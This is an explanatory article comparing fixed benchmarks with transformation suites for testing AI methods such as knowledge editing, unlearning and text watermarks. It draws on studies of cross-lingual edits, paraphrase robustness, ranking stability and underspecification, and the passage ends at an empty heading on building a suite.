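# Testing AI Methods on One Benchmark or Across Families of Transformations

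## Benchmarks, transformations and claims about a method

Researchers usually support a new AI method with its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. A *method* here is a technique used on or with an AI model, such as a watermark that marks text as machine-written or a procedure for deleting a piece of knowledge. Researchers can also test a method by systematically changing the questions, the model's text or the model itself, and recording where the method stops working. The two kinds of test can lead to very different conclusions about the same method.

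Knowledge editing, which changes single facts inside a trained language model without retraining it, is a good example. AlphaEdit is one of the stronger methods. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used it to write new facts into Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, with English text only. The facts came from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false statements. They counted an edit as a success if the model afterwards gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The success rate was 97% in English, 90% in German, about 58% in Hindi and Chinese, and 54% in Urdu.

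Even those last figures overstate how well the method works, because a model that never knew a fact in Hindi may have favoured the new answer before the edit, and that case would still count as a success. Verma and colleagues also measured how much each edit shifted the odds of the new answer over the old one. In English the average shift was 7.9 on a natural-log scale, which multiplies the odds by roughly 2,600. In Hindi it was 0.29, a factor of 1.3, so the edits had little effect there.

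The reason is that AlphaEdit treats part of the network as a lookup table. The subject of a question produces a "key", a list of numbers, and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) turn the key into a "value" that leads to the answer. The edit changes the weights so that the English key leads to a new value. A Hindi question about the same subject produces a different key, and by Verma and colleagues' measure less than 8% of the change carries over to it. For German, the share peaks at about 40%. How much an edit carries over also depends on the model. On Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google, AlphaEdit's English edits shifted the Hindi answers by 8.6 on the same log scale, compared with 13.8 for the English answers.

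Bad translation of the test questions could in principle explain such a gap. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, guarded against this by writing 1,010 items about Chinese history, literature and other subjects in Chinese, then matching them with English versions. When they edited Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, an older editing method, edits made in Chinese succeeded 63% of the time in Chinese and 20% in English. Edits made in English succeeded 75% of the time in English and 44% in Chinese.

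A *fixed benchmark*, such as CounterFact in English, is one set of test items in one wording, scored the same way for every method. The original wording of an item is its *canonical form*. A *transformation* is a defined change to a test input or to a model's output or weights, such as translating a question into Hindi. All translations together form a *transformation family*, and so do all paraphrases. A *transformation suite* applies several families and gives a result for each. The *property* under test is what the makers of a method say it achieves, here that the model now holds the new fact.

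Whether the English score was enough depends on the claim it had to support. Suppose the claim was that AlphaEdit is better than ROME, an earlier editing method. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit leads in all five languages that Verma and colleagues tried, by 97% to 51% in English and 59% to 50% in Hindi, so a reader could have picked the better method from the English scores alone. This doesn't always hold. On zsRE, a second benchmark, the two methods are within a point of each other in English, but ROME is 26 points ahead in Hindi. A claim that one model is better than another can likewise be true even if a change of wording would lower both scores.

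The claim "the model now holds the new fact" is different because it covers every way of asking. It is false if the old answer comes back in even one language, so no score in English can establish it. The same is true of "the fact is gone", the claim behind *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen knowledge. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) found that most methods fail to remove facts outside the language used for the unlearning. A suite cannot prove such claims either, since it contains only the changes that someone thought to include. It can show which of those changes the property survived. Where the property failed, it can give a *boundary*, which is the kind of transformation and its *severity*, or strength on a stated scale, at which the property falls below a stated threshold.

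### Where a transformation acts

The most familiar transformations change the input and leave the method and the model the same. For example, a paraphrase rewords a question without changing its meaning, and a translation puts it into another language.

Changes to the output matter mainly for methods that leave a trace in what a model writes. In a common kind of text watermark, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model favours the green ones as it writes. A detector with the key checks whether the text contains more green words than chance would produce. Paraphrasing the finished text, translating it, or inserting and deleting words reduces that surplus. Paraphrase and translation can therefore be applied to a model's input or its output, and a report that a method "survives paraphrase" means little unless it specifies which.

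Changes to the weights alter the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, to save memory. Pruning sets some of them to zero. Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one new model without further training, as Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, describe. The simplest kind of merge is a weighted average,

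$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two models and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\theta_1$ carries a watermark and $\theta_2$ does not, lowering $\alpha$ step by step gives a ready-made scale of severity.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a watermark's *robustness* to edits of the text from its *durability* under changes to the model's weights. The distinction matters because a watermark can have one without the other. Most watermarks alter the step at which a model picks its next word. Such a watermark may survive edits to the text, but anyone who has the weights can generate text without the watermark. Changes to the weights don't imply an attacker, since people who download open models routinely fine-tune and quantize them.

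Quantization can seem harmless but still undo the effect of a method such as unlearning. It rounds each weight to the nearest of a few permitted values. If unlearning moved a weight by much less than the gap between those values, the old and new weights will often round to the same value. *QUAIL (2026)* attributes the return of unlearned knowledge to this rounding. With weights between −1 and 1 and four bits for each, the gap is 2/16, or 0.125. An unlearning step of 0.01 then changes the rounded value of only about one weight in twelve.

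### What should happen to the answer

A transformation is useful as a test only if the tester knows how the answer should change, if at all. Many transformations are *meaning-preserving*, which means they leave the correct answer unchanged. The model's answer should then stay the same too, a requirement testers call *invariance*. Other transformations should change the answer in a way the tester can predict. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break? (2026)* uses seven families of rewrites for mathematics problems. Six, such as renaming things or adding typing errors, keep the answer the same. The seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is to report that no solution exists. A test suite needs some transformations that change the answer, because a model that gave the same reply to every question would pass all the invariance tests.

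Both ideas come from software engineering. Testing a program normally requires an *oracle*, a way to tell whether its output is correct, but many programs lack one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, the answer is very hard to check. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A, so the tester can run the program again with the ends swapped. If the two lengths differ, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the true length. Agreement does not prove the program correct, since it may be wrong by the same amount in both directions.

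A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, it has the form

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

Metamorphic testing checks that whenever the inputs of a program $f$ stand in a relation $R_i$, its outputs stand in a relation $R_o$. For instance, if one input is a paraphrase of the other, the outputs must be equal. The approach suits language models because many of their tasks have no single correct output. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine the two and found that the number of such studies has grown quickly since 2024.

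CheckList, introduced by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), is an influential version for language processing. It is built around invariance tests and "directional expectation" tests, alongside simple cases with known answers. They tried it on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. In one invariance test, swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines should not have changed the result, but it did in 7% of cases for Microsoft's service, 15% for Amazon's and 21% for Google's. In a directional expectation test, adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not have made a tweet count as more positive. Google's service failed that test 35% of the time and Microsoft's less than 1%. Neither test required labelled tweets.

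Cho and colleagues searched the literature and found qualifying papers from 2018 onwards, slightly before CheckList. They collected 191 relations, ran 36 of them on three language models in about 560,000 tests, and found an average failure rate of 18%. When they checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Because so many failures can be false alarms, a suite needs a *validity gate*, a check that each transformed item is still a fair test before it is added to the suite.

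### One grid, several scores

When each question has several wordings, there is more than one way to add up the results. Suppose someone edits five facts into a model, then asks about each in the original wording and in three paraphrases. A tick means the model gives the new fact.

| Fact | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
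| 3 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

A fixed benchmark would use only the first column, giving a score of 4 out of 5, or 80%. The average over all four wordings is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The *strict score*, the share of items answered correctly in every version tested, is 20%, because only fact 1 is answered correctly in all four wordings. The *worst-case score* is 40%, the lowest score for any single wording, which occurs under paraphrase 2.

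The average doesn't show how errors are distributed across facts. If the same twelve ticks filled the first three rows and left the last two empty, the average would still be 60%, but the strict score would also be 60%. That model would get three facts right in every wording and two wrong in every wording, while the model in the table gets only one fact right in every wording. The strict score is the closest match for a claim like "the fact is now in the model". However, adding wordings can lower the strict score but never raise it, so strict scores from suites of different sizes are not comparable.

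Real models show the same pattern in a milder form. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, with random variation in the answers switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 94.0% to 89.7% on a set of school mathematics problems. But on up to 23% of questions, a model's grade on the original wording differed from its most common grade across the different wordings.

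Those models are now old, but the gap persists in current ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses families of four closely related tasks that most people find easy. The five best models succeed on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average falls to 85.8% when a family counts only if all four tries at each of its four tasks succeed. This is stricter than a strict score over paraphrases, because it includes repeated tries and the variants can have different answers. The paper also kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development, which makes the set harder than a random sample of easy questions. Still, if a model failed 3% of the time at random, only about 61% of families would pass all sixteen tries. The real figure is much higher, so the failures must cluster on particular tasks, which a search could find.

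## The case for one fixed benchmark

Much of the case for fixed benchmarks comes from Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. In an essay for the institute, he concedes the standard complaints, for instance that researchers tune their models to the test and that high scores often don't carry over to real use, but notes that benchmarks drove progress anyway. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) attributes this to benchmarks being good at ranking models, even though they are poor at showing how well any one model performs. If model A beats model B on one decent test, A will usually beat B on another, even if both score much lower there.

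If Hardt is right, testing every method under dozens of transformations could be a lot of work for little gain, because the scores would change but a reader comparing two methods would still choose the same one.

### What a held-out test set measures

The statistical idea behind a benchmark is the *holdout method*. Researchers split their data in two, train models on one part and keep the other part for testing. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what the resulting score measures. For a model $f$ and a test set of $n$ questions $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the error on the test is

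$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where in the simplest case $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This number is an estimate of the *expected error*, the error rate the model would have on an endless supply of similar questions. The estimate is sound under three conditions. The test items must have had no influence on the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them. With 10,000 items, chance alone will rarely move an accuracy figure by more than one percentage point.

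DARPA, the research agency of the US military, made testing on a fixed benchmark standard in the late 1980s. Researchers had promised machine vision and translation for years without delivering, and the agency needed a way to tell whether the research it funded was making progress. It published training data for narrowly defined problems and scored everyone's systems on unseen data.

Comparisons between models are more precise when the models answer the same questions. Suppose model A answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 82%. If each model had its own random set of questions, the two-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.8 points and could easily be due to chance. If both models answer the same questions, only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If there are 60 such questions, and B gets 40 of them right and A gets 20, the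 standard error is about 0.8 points, and the same gap is good evidence that B is better.

Fixed items also save work, because a researcher can compare a new method with results from years ago without running the old methods again. And they make it harder to pick a flattering test after the fact. If a researcher compares two equally good methods under ten unrelated transformations, and each comparison is a coin toss, the new method has a 99.9% chance of winning at least one, and the researcher can report that one. Researchers can't do this when the whole field uses the same items. This protection weakens as benchmarks multiply, because researchers can then choose among benchmarks.

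Test sets that change have their own problems. In a "dynamic" benchmark, people keep adding items that current models get wrong, so the test gets harder as models improve. Hardt's group proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### Scores fall but the order holds

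Researchers broke the first condition of the holdout method almost from the start. They put the test set on the internet and tested against it repeatedly, keeping whatever raised the score, although under statistical theory they should have kept it locked away. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because, according to the theory, they shouldn't have worked.

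Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage this had done. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, the labelled photographs central to the deep learning boom of the 2010s. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same website the original team had used, uploaded in a similar period, and hired crowd workers to label them under the original instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of existing models on 10,000 of the new images. Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, as a few of the ImageNet results show.

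| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%.$$

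A model that was one point ahead on the old images was about 1.1 points ahead on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.7. These slopes are evidence against the idea that accuracy dropped because researchers had fitted their models to the particular images in the old test sets. In that case the later models, which came out of more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracies matched the original ones almost exactly. So an accuracy figure can depend heavily on minor details of how people cleaned the data, even when the ranking of models doesn't.

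Recht and colleagues had tried to copy ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried to make a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping its size, 1,000 classes with 1,000 examples each. They chose classes that don't occur in ImageNet and took their pictures from a huge web crawl. Software assigned the labels by comparing each picture's caption with the definition of the class. No human checked the labels, so many are wrong. A classifier could identify which of the two datasets a picture came from 97% of the time.

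Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs for image classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on the new data. Because hoping for a particular order might have biased their tuning, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget. Accuracy ran from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. Each design's improvement over AlexNet was also nearly the same on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.99. When they applied 17 image transformations, such as blurring and cropping, to both test sets, the rankings on the two datasets still nearly matched.

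Simple arithmetic shows how a ranking can survive when the scores don't. If a share $1-\alpha$ of the labels in a test set is random, a model with true accuracy $s$ will score about

$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)p,$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of pure guessing. Every score shrinks, but since the same $\alpha$ and $p$ apply to every model, no two models change places. With 1,000 classes $p$ is close to zero, so even the ratios between scores survive. If 30% of the labels were random, accuracies of 85% and 57% would become about 60% and 40%, which happens to match the range on ImageNot. This can't be the whole story there, because the models also learned from the bad labels and the pictures vary more. But any change that hurts all models in the same way will leave a ranking intact.

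The evidence is weaker for models with similar scores. The nine designs on ImageNot span a decade of rapid improvement, so even a poor test would probably rank ConvNeXt above AlexNet. At the top of Recht and colleagues' list, where fractions of a point separate the models, the first model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first.

### Paraphrased questions for language models

The image experiments replaced the test items. Researchers have tested language models more directly, by keeping the items and changing their wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six popular benchmarks, covering school science, common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each question, about 265,000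 in total, and kept the answer options and their order the same. They gave every version to 34 models and used each model's most probable answer to exclude random variation. Testing all six wordings required about 10.8 million answers, compared with 1.8 million for the original wording alone.

To compare rankings they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and counts how often two rankings agree on which is better:

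$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. To get the paraphrased scores, Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of wordings for each benchmark and took each model's median accuracy. Tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. The 34 models make 561 pairs, so fewer than about 28 pairs changed order on each benchmark.

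Most scores fell when the questions were paraphrased. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, 28 models did better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did worse. No single bad paraphrase seems responsible, since average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth. Individual answers were less stable than the rankings. On average, a model gave at least two different answers across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions. In Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase experiment, averages also stayed steady while individual answers changed.

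This is close to a direct test of Hardt's view, and it supports that view. Anyone who wanted to know which of the 34 models were better at school science could have used only the original wording and done one-sixth of the work.

However, the wide spread in the models' accuracy makes the result look stronger than it is. Average accuracy runs from 87% down to 24%, and the bottom six models do no better than guessing. No reasonable change of wording will put those six above the leaders. The five best models all score between 83% and 87%, and a high tau over the whole list is weak evidence that their order would hold. About three-quarters of the models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier. One of the 34 tested models wrote the paraphrases, and Lunardi and colleagues call for further checks on them. Some paraphrases may have changed the question, which would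 lower scores without showing anything about the models. They covered only multiple-choice questions, so the finding may not extend to tasks where a model writes its own answer.

### Unequal preparation

Rewording a benchmark seems to disturb its ranking only a little, while switching to a different benchmark disturbs it much more, at least for language models. In the ImageNet era, everyone trained on the same images, so a better score was evidence of a better method. Language models learn from large collections of web text that vary between developers, and outsiders often don't know what is in them. One model may have seen far more material resembling a particular test than another.

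Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this *training on the test task* in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from leakage, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. A developer who adds thousands of school mathematics problems to the training data isn't cheating, and the model may well become more useful. But its lead on a mathematics benchmark may then come from that preparation, and a rival could catch up with a little similar training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say this could explain why some families of models seem superior to others. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports Hardt's view that benchmarks are currently fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

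Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed fixing this by fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tried this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. Without this fine-tuning, the average tau between the rankings of two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that roughly 24% of all pairs of models were ranked in opposite orders. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks on the same subject, with a tau of 0.55 for mathematics.

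They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions and picked the best version using separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks now ranked 12% of pairs of models differently, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The change was largest for outliers such as NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

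In models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, fine-tuning seems to have brought out differences in quality that already existed, rather than created agreement by making the models more alike. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in any of the models' training data. For these models, the measure predicted the rankings after fine-tuning with an average tau of 0.78. For models that had been through instruction training, the figure was only 0.51.

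Transformation suites can also include fine-tuning, to test whether a property survives it, for example whether a deleted fact comes back. Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tune every model so that all are equally prepared for the test, and it doesn't matter to them if all the scores go up. This is a problem when testing unlearning, because practice questions about the deleted topic could restore the knowledge that was supposed to be gone.

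Train-before-test has practical limits too. It needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks don't provide, and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, which some companies don't offer. Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters. Their rankings also reflect what models could do after this training. The researchers acknowledge that someone who plans to use a model without further training still needs the ordinary score.

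In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) remove the need for a training set. Their version uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that answers earning a reward become more likely. They first use one question with a known answer to teach the model what the task looks like. The model then practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the correct answers. It answers each question several times, and the most common answer is rewarded as if it were correct.

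Training on the test questions can cause overfitting. To check for this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other. The models did almost equally well on both. Their method was also more consistent than ordinary fine-tuning. One model's accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the training data used for ordinary fine-tuning, but by less than one point depending on the example their method started from.

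Wang and Heckel's main result is a warning about claims that a training method makes language models reason better. Many groups have supported such claims with benchmark scores. Wang and Heckel collected several models that these methods had produced from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the published figures, these models beat the base model by 27 points on average. The gap almost disappeared after every model, including the base model, had gone through the same preparation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the answers of a much stronger model, was one of the exceptions and kept a consistent lead. The original difference in benchmark scores was real, but for most of the methods it came mainly from familiarity with this kind of problem.

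### When tasks disagree about the order

Since a language model can attempt almost any task, developers often combine many tasks into one benchmark and publish one overall ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such a benchmark to an election, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. Some benchmarks rank models by their average score, while others use only the order of the models on each task and rank them by how often they beat one another.

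A result from voting theory applies to benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. One condition is that the order of A and B should depend only on how the voters order A and B, not on the other candidates. Benchmarks that count wins violate this condition, as an example from Zhang and Hardt shows. Three models compete on nine tasks. The order is A, B, C on four tasks; B, C, A on three; and C, A, B on two. Someone then adds a fourth model, D, without changing the order of the other three on any task.

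| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |
| **Wins for A** | 10 | 16 |
| **Wins for B** | 10 | 19 |
| **Wins for C** | 7 | 9 |

A and B were tied, but adding D put B ahead because B beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem, but noise in one task's labels can then change which model leads. Suppose model A scores 90% and 60% on two yes-or-no tasks, and model B scores 70% and 75%. A leads on average, by 75% to 72.5%. If half the labels on the first task become random, A's score there drops to 70% and B's to 60%. A is still better at that task, but the averages are now 65% and 67.5%, so B leads. The noise halved the gap between the models on the first task, which reduced that task's influence on the average.

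Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes could disturb real benchmarks, and how much the tasks in each benchmark disagreed beforehand. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, the two measures had a correlation of 0.96. The tasks in GLUE, an older set of language tests, are much alike, and the worst change they found reversed the order of 11% of the pairs of models. For OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science, the figure was 54%. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, across eleven benchmarks that count wins. In more than half of those, adding well-chosen weak models could move a leading model by at least half the length of the list of leaders.

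These are worst cases. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive change, and their search could randomise nearly all the labels of a task. When they required at least half the labels in each task to stay intact, which is a more realistic level of noise, the change still reversed 13% of pairs on OpenLLM, down from 54%.

A transformation suite faces the same difficulty if its makers reduce it to a single ranking, because each transformation family then acts as a task. The difficulty is small for paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues found that they barely change the order of models, which also means that they add little to a ranking. It is larger for translation, which can separate methods that score almost the same in English, as it did with AlphaEdit and ROME on zsRE. There is no neutral way to choose the languages or their weights, and the winner on an average over languages would depend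 on both.

The trade-off comes from combining results, so it doesn't apply to a suite that reports each family separately. It also doesn't affect a claim about one method alone, such as "the detector still catches 90% of the text after paraphrasing". A worst-case score depends only on a method's own results, so a weak new competitor can't change it, but a single harsh transformation can determine it. But when results are kept separate, a reader who has to pick one method may find that one is better under paraphrase and another under translation, and will have to decide which matters more.

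### What a ranking leaves open

The main objection to relying on a fixed benchmark is that the ranking of methods can stay the same even when every method fails. In Verma and colleagues' tests on CounterFact, AlphaEdit kept its lead over ROME even in Hindi, where AlphaEdit's edits had little effect. Similarly, if five unlearning methods all leave the dangerous knowledge easy to recover, one of them will still rank first.

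Freiesleben and Zezulka explain why a score can't close this gap by itself. Under the holdout conditions, a score supports conclusions about performance on questions drawn from the same population as the test. Anyone who draws a wider conclusion has to state the further assumptions it needs and give evidence for them. For instance, to conclude from a good English score on CounterFact that a model has learned the fact, one has to assume that the language of the question makes no difference.

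Salaudeen and Hardt treat benchmarks as a tool for advancing science and warn readers not to extend their findings to benchmarks as measures of what a model can do. A reliable ranking of methods may be enough for advancing science. Researchers raised accuracy on ImageNet from 57% to 85% by repeatedly adopting whichever design ranked higher, and the designs they chose were also better on data that looked nothing like ImageNet. Developers of watermarks or unlearning methods could make progress in the same way without knowing how well the current best method works in absolute terms.

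That reply defends the benchmark by limiting what a score can show. The developers of the top-ranked unlearning method could say that it removes more knowledge than its rivals do on the shared test, but that result wouldn't establish that the knowledge is gone, which is what a company would need to know when deciding whether to release the model's weights.

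## The case for a suite of transformations

The main argument for a transformation suite is that a company that releases a model's weights can't control what people do with the model afterwards. People will ask about a deleted topic in different wording and in other languages, and some will train the model further. A claim that the knowledge is gone has to hold under all of these conditions, and a fixed benchmark tests only one.

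In symbols, let $T$ be the set of transformations that a claim covers, and let $s(t)$ be the method's score under transformation $t$. The claim is that

$$s(t) \ge c \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } T,$$

where $c$ is the lowest acceptable score. A fixed benchmark measures $s(t_0)$, where $t_0$ is the transformation that changes nothing. To get from that one number to the claim, a reader has to assume that the score is about as good everywhere else in $T$. A suite measures more points, so the reader has to assume less.

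Such assumptions are often reasonable. A few correct sums are good evidence that a calculator will get the others right, because engineers know how it works. The inference is much weaker for neural networks, since two models can have the same test score and still behave differently on other inputs.

### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem across images, language, medicine and genetics. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The test score then gives no reason to prefer the model that behaves as intended over the others.

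Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(\beta\,\frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{D}\right) I,$$

where $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $N$ is the population, $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. At first almost everyone can catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data reveal only this difference. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ it is 0.2 per day, and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second less than 5%.

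Large neural networks have far more than two undetermined numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They tested all 50 models on the usual images, on versions distorted as strongly as the test allowed, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

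| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The 50 models were practically tied on the original images, but on pixelated ones a five-point difference between two of them would not be unusual. Accuracy on the original images did not reliably predict accuracy on distorted ones, and accuracy under one distortion did not reliably predict accuracy under another. With only 50 models, moderate correlations could have gone undetected.

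These results are compatible with the stable rankings that Salaudeen and Hardt found, because their nine designs differed much more in accuracy. A benchmark can separate a weak design from a strong one without showing which of several models with nearly equal scores is better. This limitation matters most to someone choosing among leading methods.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, so the versions were about equally good at the task. The researchers then checked whether the models associated professions with gender, for example by rating sentences about a doctor as closer to sentences about a man than to sentences about a woman. The correlation between these associations and the real share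 of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. A developer who wanted a model that didn't rely on gender could have picked either kind without knowing it.

### Benchmark questions as a sample

Psychologists can't observe a trait like intelligence directly, so they assess a test's *construct validity*, or how well its score supports conclusions about the trait. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applied this idea to language models. For the study, 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

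They treat the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so how the questions are chosen matters. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and just 7.0% used random sampling alone. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. The review also recommends asking the same question in several phrasings. Human exams seldom do this, but language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

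The percentages are rough, because much of the coding required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's evidence that many benchmarks are poor samples doesn't show that a suite is a good one, because the makers of a suite also choose their transformations by hand.

Random sampling is better for testing a claim about average performance, but it is less useful for a claim that allows no exceptions. A method that fails on about 3% of paraphrases still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 drawn at random. A suite tests the kinds of change where failure is plausible, so its average score isn't representative.

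A suite also lets researchers check whether they are measuring one property or several. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws on a criterion from psychology that several measures of an ability should agree before anyone trusts them to measure it. If a model reproduces edited facts under paraphrase but not under translation, then "the model holds the new fact" describes two properties, and one combined score would hide the difference.

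### How to build a suite

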